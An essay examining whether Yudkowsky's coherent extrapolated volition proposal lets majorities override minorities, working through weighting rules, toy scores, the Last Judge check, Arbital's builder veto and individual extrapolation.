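# Does coherent extrapolated volition let majorities override minorities?

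## How coherent extrapolated volition weighs agreement against objection

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, ought to do (*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, 2004). The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and it would act where those idealised wishes agree. Critics object that acting on agreement gives power to the larger side. Whether it does depends on how the AI weighs the people who agree against those who object.

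Yudkowsky worried that under simpler plans, an AI might pursue a badly chosen goal literally. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, may fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also worried that programmers who write their own moral principles into such a machine would impose those principles, including any mistakes, on everyone. He thought programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else, so he looked for a way to refer the choice back to humanity. Programmers would start a procedure he called the "initial dynamic", which may replace itself with whatever humanity's extrapolated volition prefers. The replacement need not be CEV or even an AI. He has since narrowed the proposal's use. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia article that Yudkowsky and others last edited in August 2023, recommends CEV only to builders who are extremely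 confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal, and not for the first advanced AI that anyone builds.

### From one person's wish to humanity's decision

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he asked for A only on the guess that it held the diamond. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him.

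An extrapolated volition is what a person would want after four improvements of this kind, according to Yudkowsky. The first is knowing more, as with Fred and the boxes. The second is thinking faster, which also covers thinking better. A man who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a much simpler way and prefer it. The third is being more the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If a Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan with horror, Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The fourth is having "grown up farther together". People change one another's minds, so the AI has to model them interacting rather than deciding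 alone.

As in the murder case, some hostility towards minorities is excluded before any wishes are counted, but only when the people who feel it already wish to be rid of it, as Fred does. If a man hates his neighbours and on reflection approves of hating them, his hatred remains part of his extrapolated volition.

The AI then combines the extrapolated volitions of everyone now alive into a single output. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI treats its own decision process as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would *decide*. Michael Roy Ames had suggested on the SL4 mailing list that the AI would instead consult humanity's volition as data to learn what people want. Yudkowsky's reply of 12 June 2004, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, rejects this because a machine with the goal of satisfying human wishes could succeed by altering people until their wishes were easy to satisfy.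 He also regarded deciding as the more general notion, since human choices do not always fit a tidy scale of wants.

An AI that stands in for humankind's decision needs some rule for cases where people disagree, even if the rule is to do nothing, because it cannot both lengthen everyone's life and leave lifespans unchanged. An AI that only listed humanity's wishes would not need such a rule, since an accurate list can contain contradictions.

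### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

The AI has to judge the quality of its information about each side of a disagreement before it can compare the two sides. Yudkowsky uses three quantities for this and calls them ad hoc.

Spread is how unpredictable your extrapolated volition is. For example, your volition about bananas has spread if the best anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting one tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if given one but would complain if refused one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain your extrapolated volition to your present self. At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard it explained, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. Yudkowsky puts Fred's repudiation of the murder here. At a long distance,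 you would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

Coherence is strong agreement, not countered by strong disagreement, among many extrapolated volitions that are clear and predictable on the matter in question. It rises as more people actively agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, but muddled opponents reduce it less. People who do not care either way count toward neither side.

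Yudkowsky also writes that "It should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence", and that the AI should notice objections more readily than it accepts agreement. Preventing a particular outcome takes less consensus than bringing one about. Distance, muddle and spread all weaken a case for action faster than they weaken a case against it. In his example, there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

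The advantage given to people who want to prevent something can help minorities, but it can also help majorities. Arbital gives the example of hurting animals, from which most of humanity would gain little in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly opposes it should be decisive in preventing it. But a majority might want to ban a minority's religious rite or way of bringing up children. Such a ban would rule out only a narrow part of the future, so under Yudkowsky's rules it would need less agreement than a positive programme would. The minority's objection would also weigh heavily against the ban, and Yudkowsky does not say which consideration would prevail.

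### Sixty per cent against ten

The one case of unequal numbers that Yudkowsky attaches to these rules comes with the remark that coherence "is not a simple question of a majority vote". A minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity, he writes, might give way to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. He gives no formula, and later in the same paper he partly withdrew the weighing rules. A toy score, which is an illustration and not his, shows how the case could come out as he describes. Multiply each side's share of humanity by the strength of its wish and by its clarity, with strength and clarity each running from 0 to 1:

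- the 60% score 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06
- the 10% score 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.10

The minority wins even if objections get no extra weight. The other 30% of humanity have no view, so they are left out of the sum. But the result is fragile. If the majority's wish were twice as strong, at 0.4, its score would rise to 0.12, and it would win unless an objection counted for more than 1.2 times as much as support. If the majority stayed as it was but the minority were half muddled, the minority's score would fall to 0.05 and it would also lose.

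Critics worry about cases in which the majority's wishes are strong and clear. Suppose the minority's wishes are equally strong and clear, and an objection counts *k* times as much as support. The minority then blocks the majority only if *k* is greater than the majority's share divided by the minority's.

| Majority and minority | An objection must weigh more than |
|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 1.04 |
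| 80% and 20% | 4 |
| 60% and 10% | 6 |
| 95% and 5% | 19 |
| 99% and 1% | 99 |

If the AI gives objections even slightly more weight than agreement, a 49% minority can block the majority. For a 1% minority to do so, one person's objection would have to outweigh the agreement of 99 others. Yudkowsky says that blocking agreement should be easier than establishing it, but he never says how much easier, and whether small minorities are protected depends on that.

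Strength of feeling can partly protect a minority, because people usually care more about staying alive than others care about killing them. If the majority's wish is only a tenth as strong as the minority's, every figure in the table falls to a tenth of its value. The 1% then need a weight of 9.9 instead of 99, and the 20% need only 0.4, so they would win with no tilt. But this protection disappears if the majority passionately wants a small group gone. It also requires a common unit for comparing the strength of different people's feelings, which Yudkowsky doesn't supply.

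Yudkowsky gave some idea of how much agreement he had in mind when he discussed a different question, whether a rough prediction of humanity's wishes would be good enough. He imagined an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people, if perfectly extrapolated, would agree on some proposition. He suggested that this might be enough for writing the procedure that replaces the initial dynamic. He did not say whether the remaining fifth are opposed or indifferent. If they are opposed as strongly and as clearly as the others are in favour, the toy score lets the proposition through only when an objection weighs no more than about four times as much as support. That weighting is far too small to protect a group of 5%.

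### A threshold that is too high or too low

The problem with giving objections a great deal of weight is that the same weight would also apply to anyone who objects to anything. Commenters on the online forum LessWrong argued over this in a thread responding to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of Yudkowsky's organisation by Holden Karnofsky, a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

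If the AI acts only on near-unanimity, a few people who sincerely believe that death is good for human beings could stop it from helping anyone live longer. If it requires much less agreement, it would have no grounds to object when 99% of humanity agreed to kill the other 1% for fun or profit. In the toy score, a weight of 100 saves the 1% from being killed, but it also lets any other 1% that is as determined as its opponents veto whatever the rest of humanity wants. An AI could even be too easily vetoed on some questions and too permissive on others.

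Most people would distinguish between the two small groups. The people the majority wants to kill object to what would happen to them, while those who think death is good object to what would happen to others, who could live longer even if the objectors chose not to. Coherence, as Yudkowsky defines it, accounts for how many people object, how strongly and how clearly, but not for whose life the objection is about. Strength may partly reflect this difference, since people tend to feel most strongly about their own lives, but a zealot can feel as strongly about everyone else's.

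The programmers have to set the first threshold themselves, because the AI needs one before it can compute its first answer. Humanity's extrapolated volition might later revise the threshold, but only through a decision that the first threshold allows. A bad revision could leave an AI that prohibits nothing or one that never acts.

One defender of CEV in the discussion expected the problem to shrink in practice, arguing that extrapolated people would agree strongly on leaving one another alone. That principle is much less controversial than a plan to lengthen everyone's life, and it would still let those who want longer lives have them. A critic replied that a large part of humanity does not now accept the principle. Some believers think they have a duty to convert others by force, and many people approve of subjugating women or particular minorities. The critic guessed that people with such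 views make up tens of per cent of the world's population. Neither side could show how much of these views would survive extrapolation.

In 2004, Yudkowsky gave the optimistic argument that hatreds tend to cancel out. In his examples, Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis pull in opposite directions, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone. This argument works for mutual hatreds but is much weaker for a small group that many larger groups dislike, because those dislikes add up as readily as love does. Such a minority has to rely on extrapolation to remove the hostility, or on the weight given to its own objection.

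### Doing nothing where wishes conflict

A simpler answer to the charge that majorities would use CEV against minorities is that the AI does nothing when people disagree. On this reading, a majority that wants to harm a minority gets no help from the AI, because the minority's refusal means there is no agreement to act on.

gRR, in the posts gathered as *All of gRR's Comments + Replies*, defended a strict form of this view on LessWrong. gRR would be content with an AI that removed threats to humanity's survival and did nothing else until everybody's extrapolated volition agreed on it. The opponent in that exchange answered that such an AI would not stop half of humanity from murdering the other half. An AI that stays out of a conflict leaves the stronger side free to attack. If 80% of people want to kill the remaining 20%, there is no consensus for the killing, but there is none for preventing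 it either.

gRR had two replies. A majority that wants to kill because of false beliefs or poor reasoning would not want it after extrapolation, so everyone's extrapolated volition would be against the killing and the AI would step in. Only a wish to kill that survived full knowledge and clear thought would leave the AI standing aside. gRR did not like that outcome but preferred it to an AI that enforced one side's values on the other. gRR also doubted that the case could arise, and had trouble thinking of any resource that would make even one extrapolated person want to kill in order to have more of it. The opponent suggested space, matter, energy and computing power. gRR thought that people need only so much of these. But a person living inside a computer simulation could turn extra computing power into extra years of life, with no obvious point at which to stop wanting more. Greed of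 that kind involves no factual mistake, so knowing more would not cure it.

Someone else in the discussion asked why the AI should have to prevent mass killing at all, since societies already have ways of preventing it and an AI that left them in place could still do good elsewhere. But a superintelligence that holds back still changes the world, because to last for long it must keep rival AIs from displacing it, possibly including one built to protect the minority. gRR answered that the first AI would not oppose a new one unless everybody agreed that the new one was bad. The opponent replied that the first AI that does not favour inaction would then take over, and the cautious one would have little influence on the future. This seems right as far as it goes. If an AI can shut out every rescuer, it is not neutral when it lets an attack proceed, and if it lacks that power, it cannot offer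 anyone lasting protection.

gRR's rule is stricter than Yudkowsky's, which requires strong agreement and not unanimity. Yudkowsky does share the reluctance to force an answer. In the 2004 paper he allows that the AI may find nothing that humanity can be said to want. When spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should not guess; it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way. Where humanity's course is not yet predictable, it should leave options open and wait for people to decide. He put the point more sharply in a later statement, which LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition* entry quotes. The word "coherent", he wrote there, does not mean that people's extrapolated volitions will in fact cohere. It means that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts". Where an extrapolation could settle in several different places, the AI should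 keep acceptable avenues open and not choose among them.

In Arbital's example, people coherently want not to fall victim to an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but they disagree about pizza toppings. An AI carrying out their extrapolated volition should protect them from the paperclip AI and not intervene over toppings. If it found that people didn't coherently want even to survive, its builders should suspect that they had defined extrapolation badly.

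With toppings, leaving people alone also keeps their avenues open, because one person's mushrooms do not take away another's pineapple. The AI cannot do both when some people want to attack a minority. Leaving everyone alone would close the victims' avenues, while keeping those avenues open would require restraining the attackers, who by hypothesis still want to attack after extrapolation and who may be most of humanity. Yudkowsky's later statement describes an AI run on a single extrapolated human, whose possible futures all belong to the same person. It does not cover a population in which some people want to close off the futures of others.

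## Eighty per cent against twenty: a majority that votes to exclude a minority

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky considered a population in which most people would close off the futures of others. Suppose only 20% of people turn out to care about being nice once the AI has extrapolated them. He thought a fifth of humanity could account for the famous acts of kindness everyone likes to remember, even if the rest were selfish. The selfish 80% would not vote for anything that hurt themselves, but they might vote for a rule letting people do anything they like with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Only the 20% who care about fairness would lose anything by this rule, so it would pass.

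The 80% might also act against the 20% directly. They could rewrite the initial dynamic to count only themselves, or ensure that the 20% grow up selfish too. If the AI divided resources equally among the people it counts, excluding the 20% would raise everyone else's share by a quarter, so the majority would have an ordinary motive. Yudkowsky wrote that under CEV as he then understood it, this was "a real possibility". He thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, because that wish seems to exist in every culture, but he described his reasoning on this as worthless.

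### Victims who have no vote

When the 80% vote to exclude the 20%, the victims at least take part in the vote. The tortured minds do not, because CEV extrapolates the people who are alive when it starts, and these minds do not exist yet. They therefore depend on the 20% to defend them.

The toy score used earlier gives a rough test of that defence. Suppose the 20% oppose the rule as strongly and clearly as anyone can. If the 80% want it only a fifth as strongly, the minority wins by 0.20 to 0.16. If the 80% want it half as strongly, because they value using their computers freely, the majority wins by 0.40 to 0.20 unless an objection counts for more than twice as much as support. The score doesn't include the suffering itself, so a trillion tortured minds would change the result only if the 20% felt more strongly about a trillion than about one.

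Defeating the rule might not protect anyone either, because an AI that stays out of disagreements would leave people free to torture the people they create. The 20% need the AI to enforce a ban, which 80% of humanity would oppose.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects that proposals such as CEV have concentrated on what humans want, although other sentient beings exist now and more may exist in future. Moret's alternative, "sentientist" CEV, would extrapolate them as well. Arbital's article defends extrapolating only humans, arguing that if leaving animals out is a mistake, humanity's extrapolated volition can correct it. Until then, the article says, people who care about animals should use some of their own influence to protect them, since the programmers have no reason to favour these people over those who don't care.

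That defence works only if extrapolated humanity is fairly decent. The selfish 80% would not correct the omission. Arbital also justifies counting babies and remote tribes who have never heard of AI on the grounds that they will be present in the future the AI shapes. The same is true of minds that somebody is about to create. But it is hard to see how the AI could count them, because the decision affects which minds come to exist, and anyone able to create voters could win any vote.

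### A strong enough win can rewrite the rules

If objections carried enough weight, the 20% could block their own exclusion. But Yudkowsky partly withdrew his weighing rules in the paper that introduced them. He had been treating CEV as both a procedure for asking humanity what it wants and a pleasant world to live in, and he decided that the rules belonged to the pleasant world. The initial dynamic could include them only if they did not make it too hard to change. He now thought that a side that won strongly enough might need the power to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely, without compromising with the losing side.

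His reason was that compromise is itself a rule about how to make rules, and people can hardly get rid of it if they have to compromise over getting rid of it. The toy score illustrates this. Suppose the programmers mistakenly make an objection count ten times as much as support. A proposal to lower the weight then needs more than ten supporters for every opponent. If everyone takes a side and feels equally strongly, a group of 10% can keep the rule forever. Yudkowsky had set out to avoid binding humanity permanently to the programmers' guess.

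A safeguard that a large majority can repeal does not protect the minority it was meant to protect from that majority. Yudkowsky gave no figure for a sufficiently strong win, but he thought roughly 80% agreement might be enough to replace the initial dynamic. If the other 20% are opponents, the majority could then remove the safeguard despite their opposition. He wanted to live in a world that required compromise over rules but not over the rules for making them. Most written constitutions do the opposite by making it harder to change the constitution than to pass a law, partly because a majority that can easily change who votes can then pass any law it likes.

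Yudkowsky also argued that the initial dynamic should not begin with steps that nobody can reverse. A permanent weighting in favour of objectors is such a step. But excluding the 20% is also hard to reverse, since they could not vote themselves back in. If the 80% made the 20% selfish instead, nobody would be left who wanted to undo it. He could reply that his principle restrains the programmers and leaves humanity free to take whatever steps it chooses. That is a real difference, but the programmers are still not neutral, because the 80% can act for humanity only because the programmers decided that a strong win counts as humanity's decision.

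### Rights that no majority can vote away

Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky answered at the end of the paper, was uncomfortable that CEV did not rule out the 80/20 outcome. Yudkowsky suggested this was because Rovner thought some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks, and that CEV was putting them to a majority vote instead of treating freedom from them as an inalienable right. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn which rights are inalienable only by asking people, because there is no other record of them. If most extrapolated people don't share Rovner's view, the majority might win.

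Rovner did not see how this followed, and his objection is a good one. Even if all knowledge of rights comes from human minds, we need a further premise to conclude that the majority should prevail. An AI could ask everybody about rights and still require near-unanimity before anyone lost one. Yudkowsky answered by asking whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of a right to have power over people who did not share it, and the conversation turned to libertarianism.

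Yudkowsky's main argument against adding a bill of rights was that it would be a way for the programmers to take over the world. He imagined al-Qaeda terrorists who were skilled enough to build a superintelligence and humble enough to fear their own mistakes, and asked what he would advise them to do. He would not want them to write their own moral code into the machine, so he thought he should not write in his. He also expected to get the rights wrong, and guessed that if he wrote ten, at least three would be mistakes.

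This argument is persuasive about rights on which the two sides disagree, but much less so about a guarantee that nobody will be dropped from the count. In Yudkowsky's story, the terrorists would advise him to extrapolate the whole world because they could not get him to extrapolate only Muslims. For the same reason, they would want him to promise that a later majority could not drop Muslims, whom he put at a quarter of the world's population. He would want the same promise from them. The guarantee is therefore not one side's private morality, since each side wants the other to follow it. But it would not be enough, because the 80% could let the 20% keep their votes and then change the 20%'s characters or outnumber them with new voters.

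Yudkowsky guessed that whatever replaced the initial dynamic would have a bill of rights anyway, which might even bind every later system whether or not humanity changed its mind. He expected the majority to complain afterwards that he should never have left such rights to a vote. His guess about a bill of rights seems reasonable if most people are decent after extrapolation. But in the 80/20 case, the selfish 80% would write the bill, and they would want rights for themselves and have no reason to extend them to the minds on their computers.

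In another answer, he wrote that he would not help people get certain things even if their extrapolated volitions coherently wanted them, and that he thought CEV should refuse too. He did not explain how CEV could refuse when the majority that wanted those things would also decide what CEV refuses.

### One person with an off switch

Yudkowsky was willing to offer Rovner one check, a Last Judge, who would see the predicted outcome before the programmers set the AI running and could only answer yes or no. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded. Yudkowsky put the principle as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers may refuse to take part in an outcome they find terrible, but they may not adjust it to suit themselves. He was not sure that a Last Judge would be necessary, and expected that a better theory of how to verify such an AI would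 settle the question.

The judge's job is difficult because a good future would also look shocking. Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to such marriages. A judge from 1800 could have vetoed the changes that freed a minority. The judge in the 80/20 case has to tell moral progress from atrocity, and cannot veto the torture without vetoing the rest of the outcome.

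If the judge says no, the programmers can try something else. Yudkowsky's suggestions included extrapolating a single idealised human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He would allow about three tries, since picking one of three outcomes gives the programmers only 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Picking one of sixteen would give them four bits, and he thought anyone who needed that many tries was incompetent. But counting bits understates the effect of these alternatives. An imaginary civilisation of nice people, for example, would give no vote to any living person, including the minority the programmers wanted to protect.

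A refusal may also be dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote that saying no before the last moment leaves humanity no worse off than it was, but he also expected that some careless AI project would kill everyone if nobody built a safe AI first. A judge who believes this is choosing between the predicted outcome and probable extinction, and might accept a future that is terrible for a minority.

Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV who writes on LessWrong, discusses the pressure on the programmers in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*. A judge who keeps saying no may seem to be malfunctioning, and sensible people who fear that a rival is about to launch something worse may disconnect the switch. He mainly discusses a version in which the judge is itself an extrapolated person. Suppose the programmers try to extrapolate a man named Steve, but because they make a mistaken assumption about what a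 mind is, they get something that is not quite Steve. This mind understands that it did not come from a human, feels that it has no right to veto what humans have started, and approves a plan it dislikes. Steve himself doesn't object, because he doesn't understand what is wrong with the plan.

Cederborg also considers Bill, an ordinary person with no special connection to the judge. The judge may protect Bill from a malfunctioning AI. But if the AI's goal includes other people's wishes about Bill and he has no say over which ones, preventing malfunctions may only help the programmers build an AI that aims to hurt him. Cederborg compares the judge to a seatbelt, which is useful but becomes dangerous when the driver thinks it makes every crash safe. The judge protects the 20% only if he or she would regard their exclusion as a reason to stop. The programmers choose the judge, so the minority's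 safety depends on how well the programmers judge character.

### More than a yes or a no

Yudkowsky thought arguing about what CEV would produce was fun but a waste of time, so he discouraged it by charging members of the SL4 mailing list, at rates from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a permanent pass. Pointing out a problem remained free, although he warned that he would bill anyone who disguised speculation as a problem. The 80/20 case shows how hard it is to separate the two, since nobody can describe the problem without speculating about an outcome.

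On that list, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2005), in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, questioned whether CEV should adopt the most common outcome. If minds that grow far beyond human intelligence tend to settle into one of a few outlooks, and the outlook a person reaches depends heavily on their surroundings, CEV might choose the outlook that most people reach, averaged over all plausible surroundings. Goertzel was not comfortable with that. If he is right about how minds develop, the 80% and the 20% are not fixed groups, because someone who ends up selfish in one plausible history might end up kind in another.

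He also thought a yes-or-no verdict was too crude. A Last Judge might prefer to divide the universe, giving each outlook resources in proportion to how often people reach it. Goertzel recognized that perhaps no one would want this, or only those who share the judge's outlook, who might make up 3.2% of the total. In the 80/20 case, a division would let the 20% run their own fifth of the universe as they liked, but it wouldn't help minds created in the other four fifths.

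Goertzel proposed repeating the extrapolation. Humanity would study the first result and perhaps change its mind. A second machine would then extrapolate this better-informed humanity, and the process would repeat until several results in a row roughly agreed. He offered the idea mostly for amusement. Unlike a Last Judge's private look, it would give the 20% a warning and time to argue before anything irreversible happened. But results that stop changing are not necessarily fair, and the selfish 80% might learn from the first one that they can win. Yudkowsky would probably have objected too, since he thought that showing people CEV's reasoning would discourage them from working out their own philosophy.

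Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, also wanted people to stay involved, and proposed that a superintelligence keep interacting with humanity and learning from people's happiness and unhappiness, instead of computing a "final" volition in advance. It would combine everyone's happiness into one value in which unhappiness counts for more. The unhappiness of the 20% would therefore carry extra weight, and would still count after the AI had started. But Hibbard gave no figure for the extra weight, and the value includes only humans, so protection for the tortured minds would again depend on how upset the 20% were. If the 80% succeeded in making the 20% selfish, the value would no longer include any unhappiness about the torture.

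### Ninety per cent against ten: a veto for the builders

Arbital's article returns to the problem with a larger majority and a more elaborate check. It supposes that 90% of people are "selfish bastards" who, under any reasonable extrapolation, would accept a world where they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. They want this so much that their wishes outweigh even a strong objection from the other 10%, who include the people building the AI.

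In that case, the article argues, the builders' usual reasons for sharing power no longer apply. Fairness to the 90% would mean unfairness to the artificial people. The 90% have given the project no support that the builders would be betraying. And the builders cannot tell themselves that they are deferring to a wiser process, because even their own extrapolated volitions would condemn the result. The article therefore suggests the following procedure:

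1. The AI works out everyone's CEV. If any extrapolated person worries about the coming check, the AI deletes the worry, so that the check cannot influence the answer.
2. It works out a separate CEV for the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. This second CEV may only accept or reject everyone's CEV and may not amend it. The AI also removes any thought that the fallback might be better, so the contributors judge only whether the outcome is too horrible to allow.
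3. If they accept, the AI carries out everyone's CEV. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates humanity again, leaving out every part of people's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would neither consult others nor care about their welfare.
4. The contributors' CEV votes on this fallback. If it accepts, the AI carries out the fallback. If it rejects the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely and its builders think again.

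Nobody has to look at the predicted future, which reduces the temptation to interfere. If the judge is a human volunteer, the article considers putting them in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the answer.

The fallback is appealing because someone who would ignore everyone else if they had the power can hardly complain when the people who do have it ignore them. This is a good answer to the selfish 90%, and it would also help the artificial people, provided that "others" includes them. But it leaves the decision to whatever remains of humanity after the AI has removed the selfish parts, which may be little more than the 10%. The contributors then exclude the majority, which is formally the same thing Yudkowsky feared the majority would do to the minority, though the contributors have a much better reason.

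The procedure protects contributors much more reliably than minorities in general. A small religious group with no members on the project is safe only if the contributors, once their volitions are extrapolated, would find its treatment too horrible to allow. If they share the majority's dislike of the group, or regard its treatment as merely unfair, the procedure allows it. Contributors may also disagree among themselves, and the article does not explain how their own CEV would treat a dissenting minority among them. The weighting favours whoever gave the most, which departs from Yudkowsky's earlier view that programmers deserve no extra say.

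A discussion below the article suggests why contributors received this power. One reader argued that equal weights are a strange way to avoid conflict over AI, because they greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who could start it. The respondent referred the reader to the newly added section on "selfish bastards" but doubted that it would satisfy them. A veto gives powerful people a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't help a group that has no power and no friends on the project.

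The fallback could still help such a group if the contributors rejected the first result, but its filter is meant to exclude people who don't care about others, and many persecutors do care. A majority that wants to take a minority's children and raise them in its own faith may sincerely believe it is saving them. Its members would consult other people and worry about their welfare, so the filter would leave them in.

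## Five per cent who want to be left alone: extrapolating each person separately

A minority whose neighbours sincerely want to save its children would be safer if the AI never merged people's wishes. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in 2004, asking why the AI shouldn't work out each person's extrapolated volition and act on it separately, instead of risking a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority". People who wanted the majority to influence them could still choose that for themselves.

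He considered a group of 5% whose extrapolated personal philosophies are purely libertarian, meaning roughly that nobody may interfere with people who are not interfering with others. The other 95% think people may sometimes affect one another without consent, and under CEV they could make that the rule for everyone. In the toy score, the 5% could stop them only if an objection counted more than 19 times as much as support.

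Rovner told Yudkowsky that libertarians want power only over themselves. He had a point, since a group that wants to opt out asks much less of others than a group that wants to convert them. But nobody can tell whether a person wants power only over himself until someone has decided which matters are his own. For example, a father may think his child's upbringing is his own business, and the child may disagree.

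CEV might interfere with libertarians less than they fear. Yudkowsky hoped that humanity would choose a few background rules and would not manage the details of people's lives. The rules would be simple enough for anyone to learn and would work like laws of nature, as "you will grow old and die" does now. But he considered this a feature of a pleasant world, and the 95% would be free to reject it.

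Separate extrapolation would not leave people entirely alone either. It would protect Fred from his neighbours, but the AI would still act on his extrapolated volition, which he may not agree with. Yudkowsky thought that a friend who has tried and failed to persuade Fred should drop the matter, but he did not hold a superintelligence to the same rule.

### A hatch that opens one way

Yudkowsky thought individual extrapolation might be a good eventual outcome, but that the AI should not start with it. He called the switch from collective to individual extrapolation a "one-way hatch". If the AI produces a single decision for humanity, humanity can decide to switch to separate extrapolation. If the AI extrapolates people separately from the start, nobody has the authority to change the rules that divide the world between them and govern how they interact, so any mistakes the programmers made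 in those rules would last forever.

This assumes that people whom the AI extrapolates separately could not agree to pool their decisions, but they could if the programmers let them make binding agreements. The 95% could hand their shares of the world to a common procedure and live under its rules, while the 5% kept their own shares. But the 95% could not change the rules for anyone who refused, and among eight billion people somebody will refuse. Even if each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that everyone would agree would be about 1 in 3,000.

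The programmers could avoid this deadlock by letting a 99% majority amend the basic rules, which would put those rules back under collective control. The 5% would be safe because the other 95% could not reach that threshold, but a group of half a per cent could be outvoted. So Yudkowsky is right that a purely individual start is very hard to undo, though programmers have options between that and a purely collective one.

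The majority may also block separate extrapolation. Humanity can switch to it only if the people being counted want to, and a majority that had already excluded the libertarians from the count might never want to let them go. Majorities do sometimes reverse an exclusion. Baum (2020) points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. But the women had to wait for the men to agree, and they could at least argue and protest in the meantime, which people whom an AI had made content with their exclusion would not do.

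Yudkowsky accepted that he might be wrong. If he later turned out to be one of the 5% and had thrown away his one chance to free humanity, then "the hell with it". He thought that would still be better than being dead, and that the choice was not his to make. He also expected that if future humanity sided with the libertarians, the majority would correct his mistake and no harm would come of it. But if the libertarians are right and the 95% never realize it, CEV has no way to correct the mistake.

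### People who might not ask for rescue

Yudkowsky asked his critics whether they were sure they did not want a tyranny of the 95%. A six-month-old baby does not wish to become an adult, though its parents wish it to. If the AI extrapolated only what is in the baby's mind, it might produce a "super-infant", a powerful mind that never became anything like a grown human being. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might likewise lack the moral and social complexity to want what the rest of us would call rescue. If each person were extrapolated separately, the AI would consider the wishes of parents or family only if doing so was part of the baby's or patient's own extrapolated volition.

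He was not certain that rescue is right. People of the thirty-second century might see nothing wrong with super-infants, or they might require every mind to reach a certain maturity before choosing its own course, as a six-year-old would have to grow to eighteen first. He objected to separate extrapolation because the programmers would be answering this question for everybody, perhaps without noticing.

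A programmer could fix some of these problems. The AI could let children actually grow up before extrapolating them, and for someone with Alzheimer's it could start from the mind the person had before the illness. Someone born with severe brain damage has no earlier mind to start from, so another person would have to speak for them. But somebody would have to decide who is immature or impaired, and that is a dangerous power to give a majority. If the 95% regard libertarians as childish or a religious minority as deluded, they can override those people's wishes and claim to be helping them.

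### What the programmers decide before anyone votes

Separate extrapolation also needs a definition of an individual. Yudkowsky wrote that under CEV, the majority could decide later whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Baum argues that programmers cannot hand such questions over to the AI, because its answers depend on how they set it up. He says they must settle in advance standing (whose views count), measurement (how the AI learns those views) and aggregation (how it combines them).

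Deciding who has standing is difficult even among humans. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and elections routinely exclude children. Baum thinks this may matter little if their parents have a say, because parents care so much about their children's success. That argument is weaker when a child disagrees with its parents about how to live, or when the majority disagrees with the parents.

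For the libertarians, how the AI measures people's views may matter most, because those views vary with how one asks. An environmentalist who drives fast will give a different answer in a questionnaire than behind the wheel. To idealise people's views, the AI must also choose whether to imagine them reflecting alone or together. Yudkowsky chose together, partly because he hoped it would make people nicer. Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. The 5% may stop being libertarians before the AI compares anyone's wishes if it imagines them growing up among the 95%, but they may become more extreme if it imagines them alone. An AI that extrapolates people separately still has to make this choice.

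Combining people's extrapolated wishes again raises the problem of how to weigh their strength. "One individual, one vote" risks a tyranny of the majority, but weighing wishes by strength requires a common unit, which Yudkowsky never supplied. Baum adds that many people hold values they refuse to trade against anything else. A libertarian may feel this way about consent, and a believer about a religious duty to intervene. The AI could then face two opposed wishes of infinite strength, and capping them would misrepresent what each person believes.

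Yudkowsky objects that extrapolating each person separately entrenches the programmers' guesses. That objection therefore applies to CEV too, though less strongly, because humanity can revise CEV's rules. Separate extrapolation avoids combining everyone's wishes, but it needs a rule for dividing up the universe.

### A universe for everyone

Simulated worlds would make the division easier, since they can overlap in ways that land cannot. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes a separate simulated universe for each person, which a superintelligent AI continually adjusts to that person's own extrapolated volition. The owner controls everything in it and can be a king, a slave or a villain. The universe need not be fair. People may share a universe if they can accept a common set of values, but each then gets less of what they want, and each needs the option of a "divorce".

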